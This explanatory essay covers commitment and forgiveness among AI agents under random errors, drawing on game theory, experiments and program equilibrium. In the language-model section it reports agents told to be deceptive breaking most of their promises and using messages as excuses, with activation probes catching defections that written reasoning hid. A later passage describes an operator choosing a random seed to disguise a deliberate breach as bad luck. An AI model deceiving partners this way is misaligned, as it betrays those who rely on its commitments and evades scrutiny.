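Operators can limit the harm per action without knowing any of the other numbers. If an agent can refund at most $100 without a person's approval, one wrong refund costs at most $100, whether a flipped bit or sampling noise caused it.

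## Whether a commitment survives accidental breaches

Spending limits protect the company that runs an agent, but its trading partners need to know whether the agent will keep its promises. A supplier might ship goods before being paid because the buyer's agent has promised to pay on delivery. This promise is a commitment, which binds the agent in advance so that others can rely on it. If an unlucky random draw or a defective chip then stops the payment, the supplier sees only that the money didn't arrive. Whether the business relationship survives depends on how the supplier responds.

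### How one mistake spreads

Game theorists usually study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting. In a long game, each player can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by threatening to punish a defection.

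The harshest punishment is to defect forever after a single defection. If nobody errs, the players never have to carry it out. But if each player takes the wrong action 1% of the time, both act as intended in only 0.99², or 98.01%, of rounds, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average (1/(1 − 0.9801)). After that, each earns about 1 per round.

Tit for tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows what follows each outcome when both players use tit for tat. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first player's move is listed first.

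| Last round | Nobody errs | First player errs | Second player errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | DC | CD | DD |
| CD | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| DC | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| DD | DD | CD | DC | CC |

One error during cooperation makes the players take turns defecting until another error, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or start a run of mutual defection. Each outcome appears once in every column, so if all four are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. In the long run, the players therefore spend a quarter of their time in each outcome, and their average payoff per round is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

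Tit for tat's long-run average payoff is the same whether errors occur once in 100 moves or once in a million. Molander (1985) therefore concludes in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. But rarer errors take longer to lower the average. At an error rate of 1%, the average payoff is still 2.90 in round 10 and falls to 2.38 by round 100. At 1 in 10,000, it is still 2.99 in round 100. Two agents that rarely err and interact only a few dozen times therefore lose little by using tit for tat.

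### Forgiveness and its price

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. In generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1990, a player sometimes cooperates after the other has defected. Too much generosity would invite cheating. Suppose a player forgives each defection with probability q. A partner who defects once during cooperation gains 2 immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets a defection with probability 1 − q, and then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as

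3(1 − q) ≥ 2

so the player can forgive at most one defection in three.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare generosity with two alternatives. One is contrite tit for tat, in which a player that defected by mistake cooperates while the other retaliates. An accidental DC is followed by CD, and then both cooperate again. The other is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, in which a player repeats its move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. After an accidental DC, the first player got 5 and defects again, while the second got 0 and switches to defecting. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

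The next table gives long-run average payoffs per round. In the middle column, both players use the strategy and each errs 1% of the time. The last column shows what an opponent who always defects would earn against the strategy if there were no errors.

| Strategy | Average against a copy | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
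| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a constant defector because it cooperates again every second round. At these payoffs, the defector earns as much as it would from mutual cooperation. With 1% errors, the defector earns slightly more than it would from mutual cooperation (2.985 against 2.951), so the strategy no longer deters cheating.

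Contrite tit for tat looks best in the table, but it works only if both players agree about who made the mistake. Suppose a payment arrives and the supplier's system fails to record it. The supplier withholds the next shipment as a justified punishment. The buyer's agent did pay, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked breach and withholds its next payment. Each side now treats the other as the one at fault, and both keep defecting until another error breaks the deadlock. Generous tit for tat recovers from this misunderstanding because it doesn't depend on who was at fault.

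The better remedy also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrition restored cooperation even faster among players that had.

Every forgiving strategy also leaves some room for deliberate cheating. Suppose a partner accepts up to three defections in 100 rounds as accidents. An honest player with a 1% error rate exceeds that limit 1.8% of the time, and a player who defects in 5% of rounds, including accidents, exceeds it 74% of the time. But a player who defects in 2% of rounds, half of them on purpose, stays within the limit 86% of the time. A party that overstates its error rate can therefore gain more room to cheat, so the other side should measure the rate itself where it can.

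### What people do

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment on how people deal with mistakes. In it, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, and each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. A computer reversed some moves at random. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The table shows the results for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, where a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8.

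| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation overall | Still cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people more patient, and with an error rate of 1 in 16, they cooperated about as much as without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an accident. Under the most common cooperative strategies, players punished only after two or three defections. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of anyone using win-stay, lose-shift, even when the payoffs made it an equilibrium. They had suspected that people would find it odd to start cooperating right after both players had defected.

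Some participants described cheating by cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame chance. The statistical analysis didn't detect this strategy, though it could miss strategies used by fewer than about 5% of people. Waiting for two defections in a row before punishing also has a known weakness, because an opponent who defects every other round is never punished.

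Errors can also make a lenient threat more credible. A lenient player might defect forever only after two consecutive rounds have each contained a defection. If errors never happened, a partner could defect once at the start and lose nothing later. Errors make that first defection risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that this strategy was an equilibrium in their game with errors but not without them.

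FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which was successful.

### What language models do

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a similar experiment with agents based on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the software reversed 10% of the moves. The agents had instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. For each combination of instructions, they played 15 games in which they could send each other messages and 15 in which they could not.

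In a game without messages, two neutral agents followed the pattern the theory predicts for tit for tat. One agent defected in round 6 to test the other, and they retaliated out of step until both gave up on cooperation. In a game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One announced its defection in a message but added that it hoped both would cooperate from then on, and they did. Across all games, messages raised the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

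Messages also gave deceptive agents an excuse for their breaches. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. In the two-player game, a deceptive agent's partner could stop cooperating with it. In a four-player game with a shared resource, the other players couldn't exclude it. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without.

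These results may reflect this model more than language models in general. Even the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them, which means much of the defection was unrelated to the reversed moves.

Language models also depart from simple strategies when no noise is added. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' moves in ten-round games with the simple strategy that fitted each game best. Depending on the model, 7.3% to 21.2% of moves didn't fit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest rates. If all these moves were errors, permanent punishment would end cooperation after about seven rounds on average at the lowest rate and about three at the highest. But some may have been deliberate moves in a more complicated strategy, so the true error rates are probably lower.

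### Dealing with strangers

Many agents will meet a partner only once and have to judge it by its record with others. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which each player sees a few of a new partner's past moves. A small share of the players follow fixed rules even when these don't serve their interests, so some records always include defections.

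In their model, cooperation can last if players cooperate with partners who have no visible defections, defect against those with two or more, and only sometimes defect against those with one. This works only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0) and 2 against a cooperator (5 instead of 3), so stable cooperation is impossible if players see only their partner's moves. Also showing them what the partner's opponents did doesn't help at these payoffs.

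A record that shows only how an agent treated partners who cooperated does help. Defecting against a defector is then not recorded, so players can punish cheats without looking like cheats themselves. Heller and Mohlin show that this kind of record can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. For this to work with AI agents, whoever keeps the records would need to know reliably who cooperated in each deal.

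### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Even if an agent never errs, others may misread what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a very small chance of misreading can destroy the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example using the payoffs below, where the leader's payoff is listed first and the action names are only labels.

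| | Follower accepts | Follower contests |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is firm | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is flexible | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader is flexible, because that earns 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower therefore contests, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better by being firm, because the follower then accepts and the leader gets 5.

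Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will be firm, it will treat any sign of flexibility as a misreading and accept anyway. The leader can then be flexible and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is always firm. In the only equilibrium without deliberate randomness, the leader is flexible, the follower always contests, and the leader loses the advantage of moving first.

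Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With a 1% chance of misreading, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader is firm 99% of the time and flexible 1% of the time. A sign of flexibility is then equally likely to be real or a misreading, so the follower is indifferent between accepting and contesting. The follower always accepts after seeing firmness and accepts about 49% of the time after seeing flexibility. These probabilities make the leader indifferent between firmness and flexibility, and it earns 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium with a high chance of firmness exists as long as the follower reads the leader's move correctly at least 75% of the time.

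Oddly, the leader in this equilibrium must deliberately break its commitment exactly as often as others misread it. It is also uncertain whether players would reach this equilibrium. In *Loss of Commitment*, Schlag and Oechsler examined several models of how players learn and adapt, and only one always led to the outcome that favours the leader. In typical cases, the players ended up without commitment, even when misreadings were extremely rare.

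In Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, however, students playing a similar game kept the advantage of commitment. When followers misread the leader's move 1% of the time, 19 of 20 leaders committed in the fifth and final round. When they misread it 10% of the time, many leaders hesitated at first, but 9 of 11 committed in each of the last three rounds of a ten-round session. Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to ignore what they see, but they did so in only 7.5% of the cases where they saw a commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds a similar pattern in theory. Commitment loses its value if followers have to pay even a little to observe the leader, but regains it in models where players are less than perfectly rational, such as quantal response.

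The leader's own mistakes can also restore the commitment. Huck and Müller mention work by Brigitte Adolph that adds such mistakes to Bagwell's model. In the example above, suppose a leader that means to be firm is flexible by accident 2% of the time, while the follower still misreads 1% of moves. A sign of flexibility is then about twice as likely to be real as to be a misreading, so the follower should contest when it sees one. This gives the leader a reason to be firm, and the commitment holds without any deliberate randomness. If the leader meant to be flexible instead, a sign of firmness would probably be real, so the follower would accept when it saw one, and the leader would gain by switching to firmness.

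Others can therefore rely on an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, provided errors in the record of its actions are rarer. In this model, Bagwell's problem would return if the agent improved until its mistakes were rarer than the errors in the record.

### Commitment by readable code

A computer program can make a commitment that others check before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing an action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain how this allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most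 1.

Such programs are fragile because a harmless difference in the code counts as a breach. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs with the same purpose that defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

One way around this is to compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that can cooperate once they have proved that the other program will. But Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

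*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes running the other program instead. Its ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If the opponent is the same kind of program, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends. With ε at 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. The program is a one-round version of generous tit for tat, with the same limit on generosity. At these payoffs, an opponent does best by always cooperating as long as ε is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program also cooperates with one that relies on proofs.

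All these programs rely on the code that runs being the code that the other side read. Suppose that each run of a program, real or simulated, gives the wrong action 1% of the time. Two exact-copy programs each defect in 1% of games, because their decisions depend only on the code, and an error in one doesn't affect the other. The Fair Bot copies the other program's errors, which build up along the chain of simulations. It defects against its own kind in about 14% of games when ε is 5%, but only about 3% when ε is one third, because the chain is much shorter. So the Fair Bot tolerates differences in code but is more vulnerable to errors in execution than the exact-copy program, especially when ε is very small.

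A deliberate substitution is more damaging than an accident. If the other side's program fails and defects with probability r, cooperating with it through exact-copy programs gives an average payoff of 3(1 − r), ignoring one's own errors, which exceeds the 1 from mutual defection as long as r is below two thirds. But if the other side can secretly replace its program after inspection, it will always do so, because defecting against a cooperator gives it 5. Reading the code is therefore useful only with some assurance that the same code will run.

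### Threats that carry themselves out

A company can also commit to a punishment by automating it, so that nobody can back down when the time comes. This makes the threat more believable, but a false alarm can trigger it. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a breach without the threat and p₁ the chance with it. If a breach costs the company L, carrying out the threat costs it X, and a is the yearly chance of carrying it out by accident, the threat is worth having when

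(p₀ − p₁) · L > (p₁ + a) · X

Suppose a company's agent automatically ends all business with a supplier that leaks its data. A leak costs the company $1 million, and the threat reduces the chance of one from 10% to 1% a year, which saves an average of $90,000 a year. Ending the relationship costs $5 million, so carrying out the threat after real leaks costs an average of $50,000 a year. The threat is worth making only if false alarms cost less than $40,000 a year on average, so a, the yearly chance of a false alarm, must be below 0.8%. If the agent checks for leaks once a day, the chance of a false alarm per check must be below about one in 46,000.

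The incumbent can make false alarms rarer without losing much deterrence, because a threat can deter entry without being certain to be carried out. In the earlier market-entry example, a company got 1 by staying out, 3 by entering if the incumbent gave way, and 0 by entering if the incumbent fought. Entering is therefore worse on average than staying out whenever the chance of a fight is above two thirds. Suppose a single detector detects 90% of real entries and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. If the incumbent fights only when two independent detectors both report an entry, the chance of a fight after a real entry is 81%, which still deters, and the false-alarm rate falls to 1 in 10,000. Two detectors that run the same model would offer less protection against false alarms, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

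The threat must also be visible to deter anyone. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) studies an incumbent whose commitment to fight is only imperfectly visible to potential entrants. If both sides automate their threats, a false alarm on one side can also trigger the other's response. Each side then bears the risk of a false alarm in either system and the damage from both punishments.

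### Telling an accident from a breach

Forgiveness would have fewer drawbacks if the injured party could tell which breaches were accidents. Where exact replay is possible, an investigator can get much of this information by rerunning the agent on the recorded input, first with the recorded seed and then with many others.

| With the recorded seed | With other seeds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
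| Breach | Mostly breaches | The agent normally acts this way on this input |
| Breach | Rarely a breach | An unlucky draw |
| No breach | Rarely a breach | A defective chip, an incomplete record or tampering |

The excuse in the second row holds only if the agent's operator couldn't choose the seed. If 1% of seeds lead to a breach, an operator who wants a breach can find such a seed in about 100 tries and then blame bad luck. Fixing the seed before the agent sees the request prevents this.

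The model's internal state may also help distinguish accidental breaches from deliberate ones. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their deceptive agents' activations at the moment of decision, and it separated deliberate defections from accidental ones perfectly. A classifier that read only the agents' messages ranked the two correctly just 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the agents' written reasoning revealed nothing. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds tested were accidents, and in those the software had reversed the move after the model decided. When the accident happens in the sampling itself, the model may have given both actions a substantial probability, so there would be no single intention for a classifier to detect.

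An agreement can also avoid the question of intent by requiring compensation for every breach. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 3. A payment of 3 fully compensates the cooperator and leaves the defector 1 worse off than if it had cooperated. The payment therefore discourages cheating. It also gives operators a reason to prevent accidents, which an excuse based on replay doesn't. But it works only if someone can enforce it.

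Seeds have another use when the commitment is to act at random. A buyer's agent might promise to inspect 10% of deliveries, chosen at random. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) notes that the usual argument for such commitments in security games is that attackers can watch the defender repeatedly and learn its probabilities. Learning them takes time. A supplier who sees no inspections in 20 deliveries can't conclude that the promise is false, because an agent that keeps it would still inspect none of the 20 about 12% of the time.

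If the buyer fixes a seed in advance, the supplier can check every draw. The buyer picks a secret seed and publishes its hash. The supplier then adds a number, and a public formula turns the seed and that number into the list of deliveries to inspect. Afterwards the buyer reveals the seed, and the supplier checks it against the hash and recomputes the list. The buyer can't pick a seed that gives a convenient list, because it has to commit to the seed before it knows the supplier's number. Provided the seed is long enough, the supplier can't feasibly recover it from the hash and predict the inspections. A 32-bit seed is too short, because a computer could try all of its roughly 4 billion possible values.

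Shared random numbers also extend what readable programs can do. The Fair Bot works poorly with three or more players, because each program would have to simulate at least two others and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines when every simulation stops. With it, suitable programs can support any set of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.
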